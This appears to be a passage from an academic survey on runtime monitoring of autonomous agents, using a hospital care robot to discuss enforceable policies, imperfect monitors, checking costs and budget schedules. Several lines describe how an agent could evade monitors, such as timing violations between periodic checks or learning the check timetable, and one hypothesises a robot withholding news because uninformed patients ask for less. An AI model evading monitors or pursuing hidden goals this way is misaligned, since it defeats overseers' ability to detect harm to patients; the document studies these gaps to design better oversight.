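A monitor that reports the disclosure to the brother at 14:30 has detected a violation but not prevented it. Schneider worked out which policies a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system's steps and terminating the system when the next step would violate the policy.

One can build such a mechanism as an automaton that runs alongside the system. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in the state "no file read" and changes to "file read" when the program reads one. Before each step, the automaton receives the program's next action, and the program carries it out only if the automaton's current state has a transition for it. The state "file read" has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send a message ends the program.

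Schneider's theorem is that mechanisms of this type can enforce only safety properties. He assumes that the mechanism has no information about the system's future steps or alternative runs, and that nobody has modified the system beforehand. The proof combines three consequences of this set-up:

1. The mechanism follows a single run, so the policy must be a condition on single runs.
2. The system might stop at any moment. The mechanism therefore can't tolerate an unacceptable beginning in the hope that later steps will redeem it, and has to reject every run that starts that way.
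3. If the mechanism rejects a run, it does so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

Halting therefore can't enforce the duty to tell Ms Rossi her result eventually. In Schneider's commercial example, once a customer has paid, an automaton can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing. A monitor could likewise forbid the care robot every action except telling Ms Rossi, and the robot could still stay idle. An idle robot complies with every policy that halting can enforce, as long as doing nothing was acceptable at the start. Idleness may be tolerable for confidentiality, but patients need a care robot mainly for its help.

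Monitors also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A violation occurs at a definite moment, but terminating the system cannot prevent it because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the system's own steps instead of seconds, termination can enforce it because a terminated system takes no more steps, but this does not help the person who is waiting.

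Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this limit precise by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three time units.
- After a request, the system must deliver within three time units, unless it stops in the meantime.

The monitor can enforce the first rule by blocking logins until it has counted enough ticks. No monitor can enforce the second. It must allow a request followed by three ticks, because that sequence complies, and it can't prevent the fourth tick, which breaks the rule. Halting works only if every violation can be traced to an action that the monitor could have stopped and after which compliance was no longer possible.

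This condition also affects the rule that the medication list must never be on the screen while a visitor is present. When the robot displays the list in an empty room, it can still comply by clearing the screen in time. The violation occurs if a visitor walks in before then, which the monitor can observe but not block. To prevent such violations by blocking the robot's actions, the designer needs a stricter rule, such as one that lets the robot display the list only behind a locked door.

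A program can sometimes determine whether a policy is enforceable. Basin and colleagues show that the question is decidable for policies that a finite automaton can describe, but it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. No program can answer it in general for context-free languages, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

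A monitor is more powerful if it can edit the agent's actions. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes monitors that can suppress or insert actions as well as terminate a program. In their later paper, Ligatti and colleagues require enforcement to be sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if the behaviour it allows always obeys the policy, and transparent if it leaves runs that already obey the policy unchanged or changes them only into equivalent ones.

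If transparent monitors must leave compliant runs exactly as they are, those that can only halt the agent enforce precisely the safety properties for which doing nothing is acceptable and a program can check any finite run. Ligatti and colleagues assume that the monitor can stop every action in the model. A monitor can't stop a clock, so their result doesn't contradict the one about deadlines.

Edit automata can enforce more. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, under the same two conditions, they can enforce every infinite renewal property. `P` is such a property if, for every infinite run `σ`,

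`P(σ)` is true exactly when infinitely many finite beginnings of `σ` have `P`.

All safety properties meet this definition, and so do some liveness properties. One example in the paper is a policy that a program which does anything at all must eventually perform an audit. A hospital might similarly require that, if the robot discloses anything about Ms Rossi, it eventually tells her. The monitor enforces this by holding actions back while the robot continues as if it had carried them out:

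| The robot attempts to | The monitor releases |
|---|---|
| Email her results to her family doctor | nothing |
| Order a blanket for her | nothing |
| Tell her about the email | the email, the order and the message to her, in that order |

The proof follows from this construction. The monitor releases actions only at points where all the actions so far form an acceptable run, so its output always obeys the policy. It eventually releases every action in an acceptable infinite run, because such a run contains infinitely many of these points. An unacceptable infinite run contains only finitely many, so the output ends at the last of them.

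The blanket example shows that the theorem requires little of a monitor's timing. The monitor counts as transparent even though Ms Rossi may lie in the cold for hours while it waits for the robot to mention an email. A practical version would hold back only the email. If all of a system's runs end, the theorem covers every policy that a program can check and that doing nothing satisfies. In principle, if staff switch a robot off each night, its monitor could hold back a whole day's actions until they formed an acceptable sequence, though this would be useless on a ward.

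Overlapping duties cause another difficulty. Suppose the robot discloses something about Ms Rossi, then about Mr Bianchi, tells Ms Rossi, makes another disclosure about her, tells Mr Bianchi, makes another about him, and so on forever. Each patient eventually learns of each disclosure, but after the first one somebody always has yet to be told, so the monitor can never release anything. Ligatti and colleagues use the same pattern, with programs that open and close two resources, to show that such policies are not renewal properties. Using a separate monitor for each patient would solve the problem if the order of actions between patients doesn't matter.

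Holding back the email also doesn't make the robot tell Ms Rossi. If the robot never tries to tell her, the email stays in the queue and the policy holds because no disclosure took place. This suits a duty that arises from the robot's own action. But the duty to tell her the test result arises from an event in the laboratory, which the monitor can't hold back, so the monitor would have to insert the missing action and tell her itself. If it did so at 14:50, it might pre-empt a robot that was going to tell her at 15:00, altering an already acceptable run. If it waited until 15:09, she might be asleep. Giving up some transparency seems worthwhile for this duty.

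Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that monitors can't suppress or insert every action. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because the recipient can't reply until the email is sent. Likewise, the robot can't learn how a visitor responds to a remark before making it. An action may also have a different effect if the monitor releases it late, as with a painkiller that a patient needs at eight. And the monitor can't insert an action if it lacks the means, such as a secret key or, on the ward, control of the robot's loudspeaker.

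### What the record leaves out

All these theorems take the trace as given. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) and *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) study monitors that may not observe enough to check their norms. A monitor is imperfect for a norm if it receives the same observations from a run that complies with the norm and a run that doesn't, and so cannot distinguish them.

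Suppose the robot may share a record only with staff who treat the patient, and its camera can recognise nothing more than a uniform:

| The robot shares the record with | The monitor receives | Complies with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| the patient's nurse | shared, uniform | yes |
| a porter | shared, uniform | no |
| a visitor | shared, no uniform | no |

If the monitor is to raise no false alarms, it can report only the disclosure to the visitor. In general, with `obs(r)` for what the monitor receives from run `r`, it misses

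`{ r : r violates the norm, and obs(r) = obs(r') for some r' that complies }`.

Alechina and colleagues propose replacing the norm with an approximation that the monitor can check perfectly, here "never share a record with anyone out of uniform". Their method finds an optimal approximation, meaning that no other would miss fewer violations of the original norm. The alternative is to improve the observations, for example with a badge reader, but they point out that this can be costly or impossible.

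A monitor that blocks disclosures before they happen may instead have to refuse some legitimate ones. If it refuses whenever a run it cannot distinguish from the current one would violate the norm, it refuses both the porter and the nurse. Refusing the nurse is acceptable if she can look up the record at her desk, but dangerous if she needs it to treat an allergic reaction.

Unrecorded events can make even a definite verdict wrong. If Ms Rossi gave consent for her brother at 14:20 and nobody entered it, the verdict "violated" at 14:30 is wrong, even though it follows correctly from the trace. The monitor can also miss a real violation if the robot discloses something through an unmonitored channel, a risk that Schneider also notes for his rule against sending messages.

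Sensors that make random errors don't fit this definition neatly, because the same event can produce different observations on different days, so the designer needs to know their error rates. Suppose 1,000 people ask the robot for records, 20 of them are unauthorised, and the camera classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. The monitor stops 19 of the 20 unauthorised requests but also refuses 49 of the 980 legitimate ones. Nearly three-quarters of its refusals are mistakes, and staff who notice this may start to override it.

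The robot can do exactly the same things in two runs with different intentions. It might delay telling Ms Rossi her result because a doctor should be there when she hears it, or because it has learned that uninformed patients ask for less. An introspective check can distinguish these cases only if the agent records the goal it is really pursuing.

Other harms appear only after the trace has ended. Ms Rossi's brother might use what he read on the list to put pressure on her about her will, months after she has left the hospital. Even if the robot's records went on that long, the violation would come from her brother's action, which the robot can't stop. Simulating the consequences a few seconds ahead wouldn't reveal it either. So the hospital has to forbid something the monitor can recognise at the time, such as sharing without consent, and accept that the rule will also block some harmless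 disclosures.

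## Choosing what to monitor and how often

A rule protects a care robot's patients only when the monitor checks it, and every check takes computing time that the robot could use for its work. Checking everything all the time would leave little capacity for patients, so the designer has to decide which parts of the robot's behaviour to check and how long it may go between checks.

### Expectations or selected rules

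Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, propose a broad kind of monitoring to make systems less likely to fail when something happens that the designers didn't plan for. In one of their examples, a driverless vehicle in a competition kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. If it had expected to move forward and compared this with its actual progress, it could have detected that something was wrong without a rule about fences.

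They call their remedy the metacognitive loop. It has three steps:

1. **Note.** The agent forms expectations about its own performance and about the outcome of each action, and continually compares them with what it observes. If it expected `A` and observes `not A`, both statements enter its knowledge base, and a rule flags the contradiction.
2. **Assess.** The agent compares the anomaly with a stored list of known types.
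3. **Guide.** The agent picks one of the responses listed for that type and monitors whether it helps. If no type matches, it can ask for help, try something at random or give up.

Anderson and Perlis tested the loop on reinforcement learners on an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. They abruptly changed the reward values after 10,000 moves. A learner with a simple version of the loop monitored its average reward per move, the average time between rewards and the reward in each square. Whenever its expectations had failed three times, it relearned its whole policy. It did better than a standard learner after large changes. A more refined version, which could also ignore an anomaly or make a small adjustment, did best overall, although it underperformed somewhat after medium-sized changes.

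Costantini contrasts her approach with this one, because she aims to monitor only the aspects of an agent's state that a designer considers relevant to keeping its behaviour under control, not the entire state continuously. The two approaches are closer in practice, since the learner in the grid also monitored only a few quantities that people had chosen. Anderson and Perlis insist that the loop be "simple and fast", so that the agent doesn't spend too long checking itself.

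The approaches differ more in what they can detect. An expectation about performance can reveal problems that nobody foresaw, but only if they make the agent perform differently from usual, which many ethical violations don't. A care robot that tells visitors everything may still answer requests promptly, keep visitors calm and meet every expectation it has formed. The disclosures can be caught only if somebody has written a rule about them.

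### What a round of checks costs

Costantini estimates how long an agent needs to check all its constraints once, on the simplifying assumption that it checks them all at the same intervals:

`O(f·m + f·(if_eval + max_eval + if_viol_or_broken))`

The `O` means that the time grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets. The terms are:

- `f`: the number of constraints.
- `m`: the time to fetch one constraint from memory.
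- `if_eval`: the time to determine whether a constraint applies at the moment, which depends on its interval and on the events that trigger it.
- `max_eval`: the longest time that the condition of any constraint takes to evaluate, including the query that fills in its variables.
- `if_viol_or_broken`: the longest time it takes to search the agent's history for expected and breaking events, and so to determine whether an evolutionary expression is violated or broken.

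This is the worst case, in which every constraint is an evolutionary expression and all of them apply. Countermeasures take additional time.

Suppose a robot has 20 constraints, and the four times are 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 0.5 milliseconds. Each constraint then takes 2 milliseconds, and a round takes 40 milliseconds. One round per second uses 4 per cent of the robot's computing time, and one round every ten seconds uses 0.4 per cent.

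The time needed for checking grows only in proportion to the number of constraints, because the agent doesn't need an inference engine for temporal logic. At each check it evaluates the condition in its current state. But the evaluation time represented by `max_eval` can vary greatly between conditions. A robot can determine almost instantly whether a temperature is between 19 and 21 degrees. Costantini's rule on commitment to goals, however, depends on whether a goal is still possible, and the robot may have to run an Answer Set solver to find out. Searching the history also takes longer as the history grows, unless the designer specifies which events to delete, as DALI allows.

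The formula assumes that every constraint takes as long to check as the slowest, so it can greatly overestimate the time needed for a mixed set. If 19 constraints take 2 milliseconds each and one takes 400, a round takes 438 milliseconds, but the formula gives about 8 seconds. A designer should therefore time each check separately and look for savings in the slowest first.

Costantini advises designers to use as few constraints as possible and to match the checking period to how fast the environment changes. The formula supports using few constraints, but it has no term for the violations that a longer period would miss, so designers can't use it to decide how long a period is acceptable.

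### The queue experiment

Costantini also ran an experiment to show that such checks don't take too much computation for agents. In it, a service keeps requests in a queue and must never hold the same request twice, so that no customer gets an unfair advantage by repeating one. She compared a program that uses DALI's own features with one written in plain Prolog, on a laptop, with up to 500 elements to add and then remove. The Prolog program was slightly faster with few elements, but the DALI program was faster with more. She concludes that her constructs make programs more efficient as well as easier to write.

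The experiment can't support a conclusion about monitoring, because neither program, as listed, contains a `NEVER` constraint. Both use an ordinary condition to keep duplicates out of the queue. Costantini also left out the checking period because she found no acceptably simple way to implement it in Prolog. The experiment therefore compares two ways of storing a queue. DALI looks up its record of past actions, while the Prolog program keeps a list and rebuilds it each time it adds an item.

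Even that comparison is open to doubt, because only the Prolog listing explicitly prints the whole queue after every change. Printing takes longer as the queue grows, so this alone might explain why Prolog falls behind at larger sizes.

Both programs also draw their items at random from about 300 values, so a queue without duplicates could not hold 500 items. A duplicate is more likely than not by the 21st item. When a duplicate comes up, the Prolog program as printed starts a new, empty queue, and the DALI program has no alternative rule for that case. It is unclear whether the two programs were still doing the same work above a few dozen elements.

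No ethical violation occurred in the experiment, and no countermeasure ran. A better test would give an agent a realistic set of constraints, cause violations of known duration, and measure how many the agent detects at different checking periods and how much the checking slows its other work.

### What happens between two checks

A constraint with checking period `k` formally applies only to every `k`-th state, so a state in between that fails the constraint's condition does not violate it.

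In the hospital visit, state 3 was the only state in which the medication list was on the screen while a visitor was present. If the robot checks every second state, it examines states 0, 2 and 4 and judges that the rule against showing the list to visitors was satisfied. If it checks every third state, it examines states 0 and 3 and finds the violation, but only because state 3 happens to fall on that schedule.

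With periods measured in time, one can calculate how much luck the robot needs. If a violation lasts for a time `d`, the robot checks every `k`, and the violation is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, then

`P(caught) = min(1, d/k)`

The list was visible to the visitor for one minute. Costantini's office controller checks every ten minutes, which is also her default. The robot would catch such a violation one time in ten at that interval, and would have to check every minute to be sure of catching it.

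The environment's rate of change is therefore only a rough guide to how often the monitor should check. A ward may be quiet for hours and still have violations that last a few seconds, so the designer needs to estimate how long each kind of violation lasts.

The formula also fails if violations and checks recur at the same interval. A robot that clears its screen every ten minutes, just before each check, could display records in between without ever being caught. The designer can prevent this by randomising the check times, which also makes it harder for a learning agent to adapt its behaviour to the timetable.

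Frequent checks don't help with a duty to do something "eventually", which no finite record can show to be violated.

### Dividing a fixed budget

An invented example illustrates how a designer could choose different periods for different checks. Suppose the care robot may spend 5 per cent of its computing time on three checks:

| Check | Violation | Cost of one check | Duration `d` | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
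| A | The robot's arm presses too hard on a patient | 2 ms | 0.1 s | 10 |
| B | The camera stays on while a patient undresses | 5 ms | 1 s | 4 |
| C | The robot pressures a patient to agree to something | 400 ms | 10 s | 12 |

"Harm" is the total harm that each kind of violation would cause in a day if the robot caught none of them, on a scale the hospital made up. It reflects both how often the violation happens and how bad it is. We assume for now that the robot prevents all the harm from violations it catches and none from those it misses.

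If the robot runs the three checks together, a round takes 407 milliseconds. To stay within 5 per cent, it can run at most one round every 8.14 seconds. It then catches every C, but only 12.3 per cent of B and 1.2 per cent of A. It misses about 13.4 of the 26 units of harm, more than half.

A better method is to compare how much harm each check prevents for the time it uses. Let `x` be the share of computing time that a check receives, so that `x = cost/k`. The harm it prevents is then

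`harm × min(1, d·x/cost)`

This rises in a straight line with slope `harm × d / cost` until the robot catches every violation, and then stays flat. Ranking the checks by this slope puts B first, then A, then C. The robot gives each one enough time for full coverage until the budget runs out:

| Check | Harm prevented per percentage point | Needed for full coverage | Received | Period | Harm missed |
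|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 s | 0 |
| A | 5 | 2% | 2% | 0.1 s | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4% | 2.5% | 16 s | 4.5 |

The robot now misses 4.5 units instead of 13.4 with the same amount of computing. If it ranked by harm alone, it would put C first and miss 9 units.

No other set of periods does better under these assumptions. Suppose a schedule spends time on C before A has full coverage. Moving a tenth of a percentage point from C to A loses 0.3 units and gains 0.5. The same kind of swap improves any schedule that gives a lower-ranked check time that a higher-ranked one could still use. When no such swap is left, the result is the ranked schedule. By the same calculation, complete coverage of the three violations would take 6.5 per cent of computing time.

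Assuming that catching a violation prevents all its harm is optimistic. If the harm builds up steadily until the robot stops, a check that runs once every `d` catches every violation, but on average only halfway through, so checking more often still helps. The best schedule then runs A about every 0.08 seconds, B every 0.6 seconds and C every 25 seconds. It prevents 11.3 units of harm, compared with 10.8 for the ranked schedule, so ranking is still a good approximation in this example.

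### Irreversible acts and checks triggered by events

The ranking does not work for acts that cannot be undone, such as reading a diagnosis aloud to a visitor. A periodic check prevents none of the harm from these acts, so its value in the ranking is zero however often it runs. The robot needs a check before each attempt, like the one Costantini's meta-rules provide.

A check triggered by an event has no fixed period, so the computing time it uses depends on how often the event happens. If the robot tries to disclose something 30 times an hour and each check takes 2 milliseconds, the checks use 60 milliseconds an hour, or less than 0.002 per cent of its computing time. Running the same check every 0.1 seconds would use 2 per cent. For rare acts, checking every attempt is therefore safer and uses far less computing time. The designer should set aside time for these checks before dividing up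 the rest.

Checking every event can take too much computing time when events are frequent. If a robot's sensor sends 600 readings a second, a 2-millisecond check on each would need 1.2 seconds of computing per second, so the robot would have to sample the readings or use a faster check. A check before an action also delays the action. SLEEC@run.time took 76 milliseconds on average, which would hardly matter before a disclosure, but Agent-C's solver and repeated attempts made ordinary tasks take nearly 50% longer.

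Triggers can also help detect reversible violations. The robot could check its screen whenever somebody opens the door, which would catch the visitor's arrival without polling. But some violations occur because nothing happens, such as failing to tell a patient her result within an hour. For these, the robot can set a timer when the result arrives.

### Keeping the overhead on target

The invented example assumes that the designer knows how much computing time each check takes. In real programs this can vary sharply from one second to the next. *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead* (Huang, Seyster and colleagues, 2012) describes a method that measures the time while the program runs. A user sets a target for the overhead, `M/R`, where `R` is the program's running time without monitoring and `M` is the time that monitoring adds. A controller switches monitoring off when the overhead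 approaches the target and on again when there is room. By this definition, spending 5 per cent of all computing time on checks is an overhead of 5.3 per cent.

They tested two kinds of controller. The global controller treats all events alike. The cascade controller divides the overhead among the sources of events, with a separate controller for each, so that rare events also get a share.

One test recorded the range of values taken by each whole-number variable in bzip2, a program that compresses files. Some variables changed once or twice in a run, and one changed 2.5 billion times. The global controller kept the overhead close to its target for targets between 10 and 140 per cent. Even with a target of zero, the controller and the code inserted for monitoring slowed programs by between 1 and 4 per cent.

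At a target of 10 per cent, the two controllers were about equally accurate on average, but the cascade controller was more accurate on variables with fewer than 100 updates and less accurate on those with more than a million. The global controller had an accuracy of zero for variables with 10 to 100 updates. There were only three of these, and they changed during busy periods, when the controller had switched monitoring off.

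This difference matters for ethics because the events that most need checking are often rare. A care robot may take thousands of steps for every record it discloses, and it may be most likely to make a mistake when the ward is busy. A global controller could monitor nearly every event and still miss every disclosure. The cascade controller is safer, although it gives each source an equal share of monitoring rather than a share based on harm.

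The high accuracy in these tests, typically 90 per cent or better at a target of 10 per cent, also won't carry over to every rule. Huang and colleagues point out that successive values of a variable are often close together, so the monitor loses little by skipping some. This doesn't apply to a rule about disclosures, because one lawful disclosure doesn't show whether the next will be lawful.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

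A monitor that switches itself off leaves gaps in the trace. Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues (2011), in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation*, calculate the probability that a program obeyed a rule when its trace has gaps. They use a hidden Markov model, in which the program moves between states that an observer cannot see, and each state produces visible events with certain probabilities. A learning algorithm can build the model from complete traces recorded earlier.

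Their example is software for a Mars rover. Every command to an instrument should eventually be followed by a report of success, with no report of failure in between. In one small model from the paper, an instrument that has received a command sends a report with probability 0.93, and the report is a success with probability 0.97. Suppose the monitor records the command and its arrival at the instrument, and then misses exactly one event. The missing event was

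- a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97, or 90.2 per cent;
- a failure with probability 0.93 × 0.03, or 2.8 per cent;
- something else with probability 7 per cent, because the instrument sent no report.

If the trace ends there, a monitor that ignores the gap finds no success and reports that the software broke the rule, although according to the estimate it probably didn't.

For longer traces, the method keeps track of the program's hidden state and of how far the rule has progressed. The rule takes the form of an automaton. Let `α(t, i, m)` be the probability that the program has produced the first `t` observed events, is now in hidden state `i`, and has left the rule's automaton in state `m`. When the monitor observes the next event, `e`, the method computes

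`α(t+1, j, n) = b(j, e) × Σ α(t, i, m) × A(i, j)`

`A(i, j)` is the probability that the program moves from state `i` to state `j`, and `b(j, e)` is the probability that state `j` produces `e`. The sum covers every `i`, and every `m` from which `e` takes the automaton to `n`. No event is observed during a gap, so the method sums over every event that could have happened, weighting each by its probability in the model. If the length of the gap is unknown, it also averages over possible lengths. At the end, the probability that the program obeyed the rule is the part of the total from states where the automaton accepts the trace.

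Stoller and colleagues tested this on simulated rover traces with artificial gaps. They report that the estimates were accurate, and much more accurate than the results of applying the rule to the incomplete traces while ignoring the gaps.

The method is expensive, though. Bartocci and Grosu (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, write that the estimation often cost more than ten times as much as monitoring the events themselves. An agent that skips checks to save time would then lose far more than it saved, unless it did the estimation later or on another machine. They describe three ways to reduce the cost or improve the estimate:

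- The designer can compute the results in advance and store them in a table. This makes estimation fast, but greater accuracy needs a larger table, and the designer has to know what kinds of gaps to expect.
- The monitor can follow a limited number of simulated copies of the program, called particles, and count how many end up in each state. More particles give a better estimate and take more time.
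- At the end of a gap, the monitor can "peek" at an inexpensive part of the program's state to narrow down what happened.

Sometimes no estimate is necessary. Bartocci and Grosu give the example of a rule that every event `a` must eventually be followed by a `c`, and the trace `a b b c – b c`, where the dash is a gap. If nothing is missing after the gap, the trace obeys the rule, because the final `c` follows any `a` that the gap might contain, although Bartocci and Grosu write that one can't be sure. Similarly, if every call for help must be followed by a visit from the robot, a visit after the gap shows that the robot responded to any call during it. For the rule "never share without consent", every gap in which the robot could have shared something leaves doubt.

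For rare violations, the estimate also reflects the robot's past behaviour more than what happened in a particular gap. Suppose a robot has disclosed records improperly in one of every 10,000 visits. Without other evidence, the model puts the probability of an improper disclosure during a gap in a visit at about 0.01 per cent, even for the gap in which one happened. If the robot has since learned to share more freely, the old traces make the estimate too low. The hospital could reasonably use such estimates to choose which gaps to investigate, for instance by asking the visitor, but a low estimate doesn't show that the robot committed no violation.

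### Moving the budget to where the risk is

*Adaptive Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues, 2012) combines overhead control with state estimation. A model of the program predicts how likely each monitored object is to break a rule in the near future. The controllers then give more of the overhead to the objects with the highest risk, according to the abstract in a University of Cambridge talk notice of the same title.

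In the budget example, the risk that the robot pressures a patient might rise on mornings when patients sign consent forms for surgery. Suppose the expected harm from C increases from 12 to 40 units. Each percentage point of computing time given to C now prevents 10 units, so C moves to the top of the ranking and receives 4 per cent of the robot's computing time. B keeps its 0.5 per cent, which leaves 0.5 per cent for A. The robot now misses 7.5 units of harm, all from A, whereas under the old schedule it would have missed 15, all from C.

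This calculation uses both the severity and the likelihood of harm, while the abstract describes risk only as the likelihood of a violation. The difference matters for ethical rules because a robot may be far more likely to interrupt a patient than to injure one, and a controller based only on likelihood would mostly check for interruptions.

An adaptive monitor can also perpetuate its own mistakes. If the model wrongly predicts that one kind of violation is unlikely, the controller rarely checks for it, finds few cases, and so has little evidence to correct the model. Reserving a minimum share of monitoring for every check would prevent this.

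Later researchers have tried to make the predictions more trustworthy. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) argues that the earlier methods do not estimate risk conservatively. A Markov decision process includes choices that nobody can assign a probability to, such as what a visitor will ask next. A conservative monitor assumes the worst about these choices, so it raises more false alarms but is less likely to miss a danger. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) combines learning with probabilistic verification to produce monitors that are automata. An automaton needs only a simple step for each event, because much of the work is done before the agent starts.

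Trace expressions are a notation for the events that an agent is allowed to produce in a given state. Costantini considers them a relevant approach for logical agents, and cites experiments in which checking time usually grew in proportion to trace length. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) adds probabilities to this notation and relates it to the work on incomplete traces that Stoller and colleagues began.

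*An In-depth Study of Runtime Verification Overheads during Software Testing* (2024), which monitored the tests of 1,571 open-source projects, notes that overhead is widely seen as a hindrance to using runtime verification in ordinary software too. All these methods were developed for software and machines in general, and none was tested with ethical rules.

### Who decides what the checks are worth

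Every schedule in the budget example depends on the numbers in the harm column. The hospital rated the harm of pressuring a patient at 12, which puts check C last. Any rating above 20 would have put C ahead of A. An engineer might rate this harm low because pressure leaves no visible injury, while a patient who has agreed to something under pressure might rate it much higher.

Costantini leaves the choice of constraints and checking periods to the designer. The designer is the right person to measure how long a check takes, but has no special knowledge of how bad a violation is for the person who suffers it. The method of Townsend and colleagues, which brings patients, carers and lawyers together to write the rules, could also be used to set the weights. In this example, the participants would only have to decide whether the harm from C is more than twice the harm from A, because the order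 changes at that point, and they wouldn't need to agree on exact numbers.

Minimising total harm can also leave some people without protection. With a budget of 2.5 per cent, the ranked schedule minimises the total by fully covering A and B and never running C, so patients who are easily pressured would get nothing from the monitor. The hospital might therefore guarantee each check a minimum frequency, even if the robot then misses slightly more harm overall. The hospital also has to set the budget, and somebody should have to justify a 5 per cent limit that leaves 4.5 units of harm the robot could avoid by spending another 1.5 per cent of its time on checks.

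More computing time doesn't help the monitor catch harms that nobody has listed. Suppose the three violations account for 26 units of harm a day and the robot causes another 14 in ways its designers never considered. At 6.5 per cent of computing time, the monitor catches everything on its list, which is only 65 per cent of the harm. Using all of the robot's computing time for the same checks wouldn't raise that figure. Costantini cites an observation that specifying what to monitor is the biggest bottleneck in using runtime verification. An incomplete list is more dangerous than a slow check because the monitor's reports don't show what is missing.

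Broad expectations like those of Anderson and Perlis can help here. A robot that normally discloses 40 records a week could alert a nurse when it discloses 90, even if each disclosure satisfied every rule. People can also look for problems without knowing in advance what they will find. If 5 per cent of the robot's conversations contain some unlisted kind of harm, a nurse who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations each week has a 64 per cent chance that week of reading at least one that contains it. She still has to recognise the harm before the designer can write a rule for it.
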